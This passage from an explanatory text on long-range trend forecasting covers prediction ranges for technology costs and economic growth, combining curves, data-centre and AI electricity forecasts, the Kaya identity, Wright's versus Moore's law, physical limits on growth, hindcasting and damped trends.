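Both formulas work on logarithms, so equal percentage errors count equally, as in METR's trend line. Converting the forecast back to plain units makes the range lopsided, which is why the random walk's range of 18 to 546 is not centred on 100. The outcome is as likely to fall above 100, the median, as below it. The mean is higher than the median because the range extends much further above it than below. If the errors in the logarithm follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the mean is the median times e^(s²/2). At thirty years, s is 0.18 for the fixed line,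 which puts the mean 2% above the median, and 0.87 for the random walk, which puts it 45% above.

Someone who wants a forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low should use the median, but someone budgeting for many projects needs the mean, because a few very expensive outcomes will dominate the total cost. Farmer and Lafond forecast medians, partly because a median doesn't require an estimate of the variance. They also note that the expected cost of an improving technology eventually grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. There is always a small chance that the true trend is upward, and compounding makes the high costs in that case dominate the average.

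### The costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on cost data for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped the other 13, which included crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. Among the 53, the yearly fall in cost ranged from about 57% for DNA sequencing to about 1% for carbon black, a sooty powder used in tyres.

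They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from only the data available at a past date. From each date they took the five latest yearly changes, averaged them, and projected the cost for every later year on record. That gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than twenty years ahead. To pool DNA sequencing with carbon black, they divided each error by the technology's own estimated volatility. The expected square of that ratio is

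(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The new factor in front accounts for the volatility also being an estimate. It doubles the result with five changes but adds only 12% with twenty.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year's change. At long horizons, this multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), where θ is the share carried over. With θ = 0.63, the variance is about 1.9 times as large, which widens the range in the thirty-year example above from a factor of 5.5 either way to a factor of 10.

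This is some of the best evidence that a simple rule can give ranges of about the right width, but it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies by their progress over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They also chose the 63% to fit the errors. Estimates from the individual cost series averaged closer to 25%, and a model with that figure failed their test. The higher figure may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. Costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

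Forecast errors shrank as the fitting window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if each technology's rate of progress stays constant. For most of these technologies, discarding old data would have made the forecasts worse. Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, typically about 10% for a technology whose cost falls 10% a year and about 40% for one whose cost falls 40% a year. Anyone with only a few data points on a fast-moving technology can use its yearly rate of cost decline as a rough minimum for its volatility.

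Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar modules, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a volatility of 15%. Modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. For 2030, the method gives a median of about 15 cents in 2013 dollars, a mean of about 26 cents and a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. It gives a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By late 2024, wholesale modules in China sold for roughly 10 cents a watt, below the median for 2030 but well inside the range.

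*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Farmer and others, 2017) later extended the method to Wright's law, which relates costs to cumulative production. Forecasts from Wright's law nearly always erred in the same direction as those from the time trend, and by only slightly less. Lafond reviews a decade of this work in *Forecasting Technological Progress*. Way and colleagues based a 2022 study on this research, using such ranges to compare the costs of fast and slow transitions to clean energy. In 2021 Meng and colleagues compared similar forecasts with those of experts on energy technologies. The experts' ranges were narrower and contained the actual 2019 costs less often.

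### Ranges for economic growth

A random walk with drift can still fail because its drift is constant. Applied to the seven census counts up to 1860, it gives a 95% range of 126 to 152 million Americans for 1910, not much wider than the fitted line's 130 to 142 million. The 1910 census counted 92 million. Growth had been so steady for six decades that the estimated shocks were tiny, and the method did not allow for a permanent fall in the average growth rate.

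In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) deal with this by allowing average growth to change over time. They summarize a series with its average and twelve slow waves, which for American data since 1947 means keeping only swings that take about eleven years or more. This removes business cycles, which are little help in predicting growth over half a century. They then consider a family of models, ranging from one in which growth tends to make up for past shortfalls to one in which growth is a random walk, and the data determine how much weight each model gets. Their 90% ranges for growth in American output per person from 2014 onwards are as follows.

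| Horizon | Average growth a year | Output per person at the end, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3% to 3.7% | 1.03 to 1.4 |
| 25 years | 0.7% to 3.0% | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 50 years | 0.8% to 2.8% | 1.5 to 4.0 |
| 75 years | 0.9% to 2.7% | 2.0 to 7.4 |

As the horizon lengthens, the range for average growth narrows because good and bad decades partly cancel, but the range for the level of output widens because small differences in growth compound for longer. Readers who see only the growth ranges can easily conclude that the distant future is more predictable than the near future.

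These ranges are right on average across the family of models, but too narrow if growth follows one of the more persistent models. Müller and Watson therefore also give wider ranges that hold for every model in the family. At 75 years, the 90% range becomes −0.9% to 3.2% a year, so output per person could halve or grow more than tenfold.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, had published an 80% range for the same 75-year horizon, and it nearly matched Müller and Watson's range of 1.3% to 2.5%. Müller and Watson think the ranges were close because the office made two errors that happened to cancel. It treated its estimates of average growth and volatility as exact, which makes a range too narrow, and it left out the tendency of American growth to recover after slumps, which makes a range too wide.

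A turbulent past can also make a range too wide. Applied to data for 1901 to 1946, which include two world wars and the Depression, the method gives a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for growth over the following 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%. With the lower postwar volatility, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. But Müller and Watson point out that many forecasters in 1946 expected a return to the 1930s, so the wide range was more sensible then than it looks now.

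*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) checked how often such ranges contain the outcome. A well-made 68% range should contain it 68% of the time. Lunsford and West used about 150 years of data, for up to 18 countries depending on the variable, and made forecasts from each year after the first 48. The table covers 92 series that tend to return to an average, such as growth in output, prices and population, and equity returns.

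| Horizon | Random walk with drift | Müller and Watson's flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 73% |
| 25 years | 42% | 67% |
| 50 years | 27% | 58% |

These figures are medians across the series. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 68% range that contains the outcome only 27% of the time should have been about three times as wide. The random walk did worst on series with persistent swings, such as inflation. It did about as well as the better methods on ten-year forecasts of output growth, productivity growth and equity returns.

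Although the flexible method's share at fifty years was 58%, it was 32% or less for a quarter of the series. Lunsford and West conclude that none of the six methods they tested was well calibrated at fifty years. That conclusion rests on little evidence, because 150 years of data contain only two fifty-year forecast periods that don't overlap. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how wide a fifty-year range for an economy should be.

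Pooling data from many countries gives forecasters more evidence. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) did this in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, which covers 113 countries over up to 118 years. Their forecast ranges were narrower than those from one country's data alone, but still very wide for a century ahead.

Another way to set the range is to survey experts. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combines such a survey with Müller and Watson's method. Its median forecast is that world output per person will grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the median, people in 2100 would be 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. Growth one standard deviation lower or higher would make them 2.4 or 17 times as rich. The paper finds that growth is much more uncertain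 than existing forecasts implied, which also makes extreme climate change more likely than they suggested.

To estimate the cost of carbon emissions, Rennert, Prest, Pizer and others (2021) needed income growth rates to 2300. Their statistical model alone produced some futures in which growth averaged above 5% or below −1% for almost three centuries. At 5%, incomes would multiply more than 800,000-fold. The team therefore interviewed ten economists, scored them on questions with known answers, and gave the economists' views more weight at longer horizons, up to 100% from 2200. The combined answers put the 1st percentile of long-run growth in rich countries at −0.6% and the 99th at 4.4%.

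Rennert and colleagues cut off the model's most extreme futures, partly because no country on record has had a century of growth below −1% or above 3%. Some trimming was reasonable, since an income 800,000 times today's is hard to believe. But it is risky to rule out growth rates because they have never occurred. An economist who did so in 1800 would have ruled out the growth of the next two centuries. Rennert and colleagues also dropped the answers of one economist who allowed for events that end civilization, so their range applies only if no such event happens.

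### Adding the spread between curves

All the ranges so far are calculated for a chosen model or family of models. Chatfield argued in 1995 that analysts usually search the data for the best-fitting model, then calculate its error range from the same data as if they had known the model in advance. This range is too narrow for two reasons. The chosen model's residuals are small partly by luck, because the analyst picked it for its small residuals. The range also leaves out the rejected models, which may have fitted almost as well but given quite different forecasts.

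The remedy is to keep several curves and add the spread between them to the spread within each. If curve i has weight w_i, a central forecast c_i and a standard deviation s_i, all on a logarithmic scale, the combined variance is

Σ w_i × s_i² + Σ w_i × (c_i − c)²

where c is the weighted average of the central forecasts. The first sum is the average variance within the curves, and the second is the variance between them.

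The logistic curve through Pearl and Reed's census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 gives 190 million Americans in 2020, and the Gompertz curve through the same counts gives 542 million. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 10% and the two are weighted equally, the variance on a log scale is 0.01 within the curves and 0.27 between them, so the choice of curve accounts for about 96% of the total. The logistic has a 95% range of 156 to 231 million and the Gompertz has one of 446 to 659 million. Neither range contains the true figure of 331 million. The combined range, about 160 to 640 million, does contain it but is too wide to be much help. For 1940, thirty years after the last count, the curves differ by only 19%, so the choice between them matters much less.

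Most of a forecast's range can also come from disagreement about what each scenario would lead to, rather than uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a large survey that asked economists and AI experts to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about progress in AI. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in their forecasts. The rest came from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, so learning which scenario was coming true would barely have narrowed the range. The 5.2% figure depends on which scenarios the survey offered and how likely people thought each one was.

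When curves fit about equally well, equal weights are usually safer than weights based on fit, which can bring back the false precision. In one of the oil regions that Sorrell and Speirs studied, the logistic had an R-squared of 0.987 and the Gompertz 0.988, but their estimated totals were 157% and 519% of the oil already found. If that region had sixty yearly figures with independent errors, the standard calculation would favour the Gompertz by about 11 to 1. But the figures are running totals, whose errors are strongly correlated, so the real evidence is far weaker.

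The analyst still has to decide which curves to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. An exponential fitted to the census counts from 1800 to 1910 gives a US population of about 1.9 billion in 2020. Including it with equal weight would raise the top of the combined range from 640 million to more than 2 billion. The growth rate had been falling for half a century by 1910, which is a good reason to leave the exponential out. There is no such reason in the counts to prefer the logistic or the Gompertz over the other, so the case for either would have to come from what was driving births, deaths and migration.

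## Checking a trend against its causes and limits

Finding out what drives a trend usually means splitting it into its causes and asking how each is likely to change. A cruder check is to extend the curve until it implies something impossible.

Many totals are the product of the factors that cause them. The electricity that data centres use, for example, is the amount of computing they do multiplied by the electricity used per unit of computing. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add. If computing grows 25% a year while electricity per unit falls 20% a year, the total stays the same, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. A chart of the total would be flat and show neither change.

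### The claim that computers would soon use half of American electricity

In May 1999 the consultant Mark Mills published a report for the Greening Earth Society, a group with ties to the coal industry. He calculated that the Internet used 8% of American electricity and that all digital equipment used 13%, a share he expected to reach half within a decade. He argued that every new device plugs into a wall and that web traffic was doubling every several months.

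Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, instead estimated the Internet's electricity use from the number of machines, their power draw and their hours of use. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, says that Mills assumed 1,000 watts for a computer and monitor that drew 150 to 200. Corrections of this kind cut Mills's Internet total to about one-eighth. All office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

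Mills had also assumed that more equipment must mean more electricity. Koomey gave mainframe computers as a counterexample. Companies were spending more on them than ten years earlier, but the power each one used had fallen by more than half.

Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on the forecast, even without data on computers. For the digital share to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years, with other uses unchanged, digital use would have to grow 21% a year and total electricity use 5.7% a year. Total electricity sales had grown only 2.1% a year since 1995, more slowly than in the decade before. If they kept growing at that rate, all other uses would have had to shrink by 3.4% a year for the digital share to reach 50%. Koomey conceded that it would take several more years of national totals to settle the question, and relied mainly on the device counts. Over the following decade, sales grew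 less than 1.5% a year.

### Scaling electricity with data traffic

*On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei's Swedish research centre, made a similar but much more detailed forecast, with scenarios for 2030. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*, data centres would use 3% to 13% of the world's electricity that year, up from 1% in 2010. In the middle scenario, they would use 2,967 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Andrae and Edler found that communication technology as a whole could use 51% of the world's electricity in the worst case.

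"On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology: Trends to 2030" projected that data-centre traffic would grow about 25% a year and that efficiency gains would offset only part of that growth. Later research puts data-centre electricity use in 2010 at 194 terawatt-hours. From that level, the paper's middle scenario implies that electricity use grows 14.6% a year and electricity per unit of traffic falls about 8% a year. The projected electricity use is very sensitive to the rate at which electricity per unit of traffic falls.

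| Yearly fall in electricity per unit of traffic | Data-centre electricity in 2030, if traffic grows 25% a year (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 15% | 650 |
| 20% | 190 |

All four rates are plausible guesses for a fast-improving technology, but the highest total is more than thirty times the lowest. The total depends on a small difference between two large growth rates, so a modest error in either rate changes the total enormously.

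Andrae later revised the predictions down. In 2021, people were still quoting figures of 8% and even 20% of world electricity. Data Center Dynamics traced these figures to the 2015 paper and found that Andrae also thought them too high.

### Why data-centre electricity stayed flat

Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi, Koomey and two colleagues recounted the world's data centre equipment in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They found that data centres used 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010. Koomey lists the underlying changes in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

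| Quantity | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Data traffic | 11 times as much |
| Compute instances (programs or virtual computers running on servers) | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Storage-drive energy per terabyte | Almost 10 times less |
| Servers needed per workload | 5 times fewer |
| Energy intensity of servers | 4 times lower |
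| Power usage effectiveness (a site's total electricity divided by what its computers use) | 25% lower |
| Total electricity | 6% more |

Traffic grew about 35% a year over those eight years, faster than Andrae and Edler's 25%. Their main error was assuming that electricity per unit of traffic would fall 8% a year, when it fell about 25%. Masanet and colleagues write that extrapolations from demand "overlook strong countervailing energy efficiency trends". That is a little harsh on Andrae and Edler, who included an efficiency gain but underestimated it.

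Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, give three causes for the gains. Manufacturers made better servers and drives, operators ran several applications on each server, and most computing moved to very large sites with efficient cooling. The last two can't continue indefinitely. A program can move to an efficient site only once, and power usage effectiveness can't fall below 1, when the computers use all the electricity.

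A forecaster could not have predicted this from the total alone. Masanet and colleagues estimated that the remaining efficiency gains would roughly offset one more doubling of demand after 2018. Compute instances had been growing 26% a year, which doubles them in three years, so the flat period might have ended around 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned that demand from AI could begin to outpace the efficiency gains during the 2020s.

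### The AI build-out

If data-centre electricity use had kept growing as slowly as it did from 2010 to 2018, it would have reached about 215 terawatt-hours in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the actual figure at about 485. The sources for the two figures may count slightly different things, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The agency reports that demand grew 17% in 2025 and projects about 950 terawatt-hours for 2030.

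The total again combines two parts growing at very different rates. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows use at conventional centres rising 40% over the same period. For those figures to add up to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, AI-focused centres must have used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 and conventional ones about 315. On those estimates, conventional use grew only about 5% in 2025.

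| Method | Data-centre electricity in 2030 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Total keeps growing 17% a year | 1,060 |
| Each part keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 1,680 |
| IEA central projection, early 2026 | 950 |

Extrapolating each part separately gives a much higher forecast than extrapolating the total, because the faster-growing part makes up more of the total each year. When two exponentials grow at different rates, the growth rate of their sum rises over time, though it may look constant in a few years of data.

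The agency's projection is lower because it has AI-focused use growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips are in short supply, and that grid connections and permits are slow. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Kauf also lists new transmission lines and the advanced packaging that joins chips together as obstacles.

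The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised the 2030 figure slightly, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this projection belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes a particular set of government policies. If it holds, data centres would use about 3% of world electricity in 2030, which would match the bottom of Andrae and Edler's range and make their middle scenario three times too high.

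Counting sites is one way to check the curve. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the agency has identified 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use 440 terawatt-hours, compared with a projected increase of about 515 terawatt-hours for all data centres. The projection is plausible if companies finish most of these sites on time, but delays at a few dozen would make it less so.

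Splitting the demand side further doesn't help much. The IEA describes AI's electricity use as the result of improving efficiency, growing uptake and changing kinds of use. Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation. Nobody can forecast to within a percentage point how many requests will switch from text to agent tasks, yet if one in a hundred switches to a task that uses 1,000 times as much energy, average energy per request rises elevenfold, which cancels a year's efficiency gain.

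Splitting a trend into parts is useful only when the parts are easier to forecast than the whole. For data centres in 2030, the supply of transformers, memory and grid connections is easier to forecast than the number of agent tasks. After 2030, shortages of all three may ease, and the agency sees a chance of much higher use.

### The Kaya identity

Climate forecasters routinely split carbon emissions into four drivers. The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya introduced the formula around 1990:

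CO₂ = population × (output / population) × (energy / output) × (CO₂ / energy)

The identity is always true, because everything on the right except CO₂ cancels. For 2019, 7.76 billion people × $10,950 of output each × 6.85 megajoules per dollar × 63.5 grams of CO₂ per megajoule comes to about 37 billion tonnes of CO₂.

| Driver | 2000 | 2019 | Change a year | Alternative change a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
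| Population (billions) | 6.15 | 7.76 | +1.2% | +0.7% |
| Output per person (2015 dollars) | 7,800 | 10,950 | +1.8% | +1.5% |
| Energy per dollar (megajoules) | 8.2 | 6.85 | −0.9% | −1.5% |
| CO₂ per megajoule (grams) | 64.7 | 63.5 | −0.1% | −0.5% |
| CO₂ (billion tonnes) | 25.5 | 37 | +2.0% | +0.2% |

Extending the rates of 2000 to 2019 gives 68 billion tonnes in 2050, while the alternative rates give 39 billion. Each rate in the last column is within 0.6 percentage points of its past rate, and the UN's population projections alone account for the first change. But all four changes lower emissions, so together they remove nearly all of the growth.

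The drivers in the identity are not independent of one another. Faster economic growth often comes with a faster fall in energy use per dollar of output, because services expand and companies replace old equipment sooner. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to growth would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%. Energy demand would rise less than output because most of the extra growth would be in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries. A forecaster who pairs the fastest growth in output with the slowest fall in energy use per dollar will therefore set the upper bound too high.

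### Emissions baselines and coal

In 2021 Matthew Burgess, Justin Ritchie and colleagues used the Kaya identity to find out why emissions had fallen below the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policies. They compared the scenarios with actual data for 2005 to 2017 and with the International Energy Agency's projections to 2040.

Most of the gap up to 2017 arose because output per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed. After 2017, they expected carbon per unit of energy to widen the gap, because the agency projected much less coal than the baselines did. They argued that output per person was unlikely to catch up with the baselines before mid-century. Without separating these factors, a critic might have blamed the whole gap on clean energy, which explained little of it up to 2017.

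Many climate studies have described RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this label is misleading. Emissions that high generally require coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates of recoverable reserves. A fivefold increase over 85 years is only 1.9% a year, which seemed unremarkable after coal use grew about 4% a year in the 2000s. Since 2013, however, coal use has grown less than 1% a year.

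Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, calculating that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, such as deforestation, which had been higher than in the scenario, while fossil-fuel emissions had been lower. The two errors nearly cancelled, as they did in the 1963 forecast of American energy use in 1980.

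Schwalm and colleagues also pointed out that the scenario omits some natural carbon sources, such as thawing permafrost. This omission is a good reason to study the effects of strong warming, but it doesn't make a fivefold rise in coal use more likely.

### Time or cumulative production

A forecaster of costs also has to decide what drives them. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which Moore later changed to every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

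cost = A × e^(−m × t)

where t is time, m is the rate of decline and A is the starting cost. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had found a different pattern. The labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is

cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast costs fall with experience. A 20% fall per doubling means a w of 0.32.

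If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law becomes cost = constant × e^(−w × g × t). This is Moore's law with m = w × g, so both curves fit the past equally well and give the same forecast. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared hindcasts from Moore's law, Wright's law and several variants, using data on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, which made the two laws hard to tell apart in the data.

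The choice matters when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose a product costs 100 today, its cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has been growing 30% a year. Its cost has then been falling 8.1% a year.

| Production over the next 20 years | Cost by Moore's law | Cost by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps growing 30% a year | 18 | 18 |
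| Yearly output stays at today's level | 18 | 57 |
| Cumulative production grows 60% a year | 18 | 5 |

If output levels off, as yearly solar installations may soon do, the cost forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law differ by a factor of three. Governments care about the difference because buying more of a technology now makes it cheaper later under Wright's law, whereas under Moore's law its cost falls over time however much they buy.

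Past correlations between production and cost can't establish whether producing more lowers costs, because falling prices also lead people to buy more. Suppose a cost falls 5% a year because of research in another industry, and production grows 20% a year as a result. A fitted Wright's law would show costs falling 18% with each doubling of production, even though production had no effect on cost.

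François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War because demand there had not depended on price. They concluded that experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. If that split applied to the product in the table, its cost after twenty years of flat output would be about 33, between the two forecasts. Wartime factories may not be typical, but weighting the two causes equally is a reasonable starting point when production is about to change.

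### Running the curve to its limit

Some claims can be ruled out by comparing them with a physical quantity. In 2018 people were saying that data centres emitted as much CO₂ as all the world's aviation, about 900 billion kilograms. Masanet and Lei divided that by the 205 billion kilowatt-hours that data centres used and got 4.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. An average coal-fired power plant emits about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour, so the claim could not be true even if every data centre ran on coal.

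The same kind of check works on a trend. In an example that the physicist Tom Murphy popularized in 2011, the world's energy use grows 2.3% a year, or about tenfold a century. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. The first row of the table assumes that the energy comes from fuels or nuclear reactions, so all of it ends up as heat that the Earth must radiate into space.

| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Years until energy use reaches it |
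|---|---|---|
| Waste heat alone warms the surface by 1 °C | 1,700 | 195 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 | 400 |
| The entire output of the Sun | 380 trillion | 1,345 |

Growth of 2.3% a year in energy use on Earth must therefore end within a few centuries, whatever technology people invent. The argument needs no data on energy prices, population or policy, and an error in the starting figure hardly matters. If the world used twice as much energy today, growth would have to end only 30 years sooner.

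Growth may stop before it reaches a physical limit. American energy use is about the same now as in 2000, and no physical limit stopped it. The calculation also doesn't show that growth will slow this century. Growth of 2.3% a year until 2100 would bring world energy use to only about 110 terawatts, far below any limit in the table, so the calculation is of almost no use for a forecast to 2050.

Murphy also argued that economic growth would have to end once energy use stopped growing. This conclusion needs a further assumption, because output can keep rising if energy use per dollar keeps falling. Murphy replied that energy would then become a vanishingly small share of the economy, even though people can't live without it. His claim about economic growth is much less certain than the one about heat, because it depends on what people will pay for in several hundred years.

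Trends usually reach economic limits before physical ones. Data-centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025 and world electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA. At those rates, data centres would use all the world's electricity by about 2057. Growth must slow well before then, but this limit rules out almost no forecast for 2030.

The check is most useful when growth is so fast that the limit falls within the forecast horizon. At the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was growing 11.5-fold a year. If the largest run cost $10 million that year and the price of computing fell by a quarter each year, the cost of the largest run would have grown 8.7-fold a year and passed $1 trillion in 2023. A starting cost of $1 million would have delayed that by only about a year. A forecaster in 2018 could therefore have ruled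 out the trend lasting even six or seven years, without knowing when it would slow.

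## Testing the method on past forecasts, damping and combining

A physical limit can rule out a forecast, but forecasters need hindcasts to measure how far a method's forecasts usually miss.

### Running a hindcast

The forecaster first writes down the whole method, including the window length, the type of curve and the measure of fit. They then choose a past date, set aside everything published after it, fit the curve and forecast every later year on record. They record each error with its horizon and repeat the process for other past dates. Averaging the errors at each horizon shows how quickly the forecasts get worse.

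A simple way to forecast the American population is to assume that it will grow by the same percentage in every future decade as it did in the last observed one. Applying this method from each census between 1860 and 1970 gives twelve forecasts at every horizon up to fifty years. The average error is 5% after ten years, 14% after thirty and 26% after fifty. The usual prediction interval around the curve fitted to 1800–1860 reached only about 4% either way at fifty years. The forecast errors are larger because they include the effects of wars, the baby boom and changes in immigration policy.

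The errors also need a baseline for comparison, such as the error from extending the latest trend. A skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the method's error to the baseline's, so a method with a tenth of the baseline's error scores 90%. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (Garrett, 2016) treats the world economy as a heat engine whose accumulated wealth is proportional to its energy use. Starting from data for the 1950s, its model scored above 90% against a baseline of persisting trends when predicting growth rates of output and energy use from 2000 to 2010. But the baseline was probably easy to beat, since by Garrett's figures growth was accelerating rapidly in 1950 and had nearly stopped accelerating by 2010. The test also covers only one decade of one economy.

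### How hindsight gets into a hindcast

Eleven of the twelve fifty-year forecasts for the American population were too high. These forecasts are closer to three tests than twelve, because they all fall between 1860 and 2020, a period with room for only three fifty-year spans that don't overlap. The slowdown of the 1930s, for example, affected every forecast whose span included it. Adding a forecast from every year would hardly improve the evidence.

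Testing a forecasting method on revised data can make it look more accurate than it was. The census of 1870 counted 38.6 million Americans, and the Census Office later estimated that it had missed about 1.3 million people in the South. With the original count, repeating the 1860s growth rate gives 47.3 million for 1880, which is 6% too low. With the revised count, which forecasters did not have in 1870, it gives 50.4 million, almost exactly the 50.2 million that the 1880 census found. Economic statistics have the same problem, because governments revise output figures for years after first publishing them.

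Researchers also tend to study trends that lasted, as Farmer and Lafond did with falling costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Electricity from coal got cheaper for part of the twentieth century, until fuel made up most of its cost. A forecaster in the middle of that decline could not have known whether it would last. Hindcasts that use only lasting trends leave out cases like this.

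Some hindcasts use inputs that a forecaster at the time would not have had. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on solar power, wind power and batteries, they estimated its parameters from earlier data but used the production that actually followed. This is a fair test of the relation between production and cost, but a real forecaster would also have had to predict production. Suppose costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grows 40% a year for ten years when the forecaster expected 20%. The cost forecast will be 64% too high even though the law holds exactly.

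The analyst may also tune the method until its hindcasts look good. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* lists overfitting, biased selection of data and ad hoc assumptions among the practices that have led energy forecasters to unreliable conclusions. The simplest protection is to set aside some years or series until the method is final, then test it on them once.

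### Damped trends

In 1985 the forecasting researchers Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a method between extending a trend forever and assuming no further growth. Their damped trend continues in the same direction, but each step is a fixed fraction of the one before:

y(t + h) = L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T

L is the current level, T is the latest step and h is the number of periods ahead. L and T are smoothed averages that give more weight to recent data. The damping factor φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the trend never slows, and at φ = 0 the forecast is flat.

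As h grows, the sum in brackets approaches φ / (1 − φ). At a damping factor of 0.9, this limit is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so total future growth approaches nine times the latest step. For a quantity that grows by a percentage, the analyst applies the formula to its logarithm. The last column below shows the result for a quantity now growing 10% a year.

| Damping factor per year | Growth still to come, in latest steps | Years until half of it has happened | Most that the quantity can still multiply |
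|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 14 | 6.1 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 34 | 107 |

Choosing a damping factor therefore means choosing a ceiling, and short-run data aren't enough to determine which factor is right. Forecasts with factors of 0.95 and 0.98 differ by only 4% after five years, but their ceilings differ by a factor of 17.

Most of the evidence for damping comes from the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. In each one, the organisers withhold the latest values of many business, economic and other series, and compare methods by their errors on those values. The fourth, held in 2018, used 100,000 series. On its main score, where a no-change forecast gets 1 and lower is better, the damped trend got 0.91 and the undamped version 0.97. Damped trends had also done well in the earlier competitions.

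Those horizons were only six years for yearly series, two years for quarterly series and eighteen months for monthly ones. The effect of a damping factor also depends on the length of the period. A factor of 0.9 a month shrinks growth to 28% of its starting rate within a year, while 0.9 a year takes twelve years to do the same. A factor that works on monthly sales figures is therefore no guide to damping a forecast for 2060.

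### Damping over decades

Damping would have improved the forecast of the American population. The table shows the earlier hindcast from the twelve censuses alongside a version in which growth shrinks by a tenth every decade.

| Horizon | Average error, last decade's growth repeated | Average error, growth damped by 0.9 a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 4% |
| 30 years | 14% | 8% |
| 50 years | 26% | 12% |

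Half of the damped fifty-year forecasts were too high and half too low. But a damping factor of 0.9 a decade is mild, and it was chosen with the knowledge that growth slowed gradually. A factor of 0.9 a year, applied in 1860, would have capped the forecast of the US population at 41 million, which the country passed in the 1870s.

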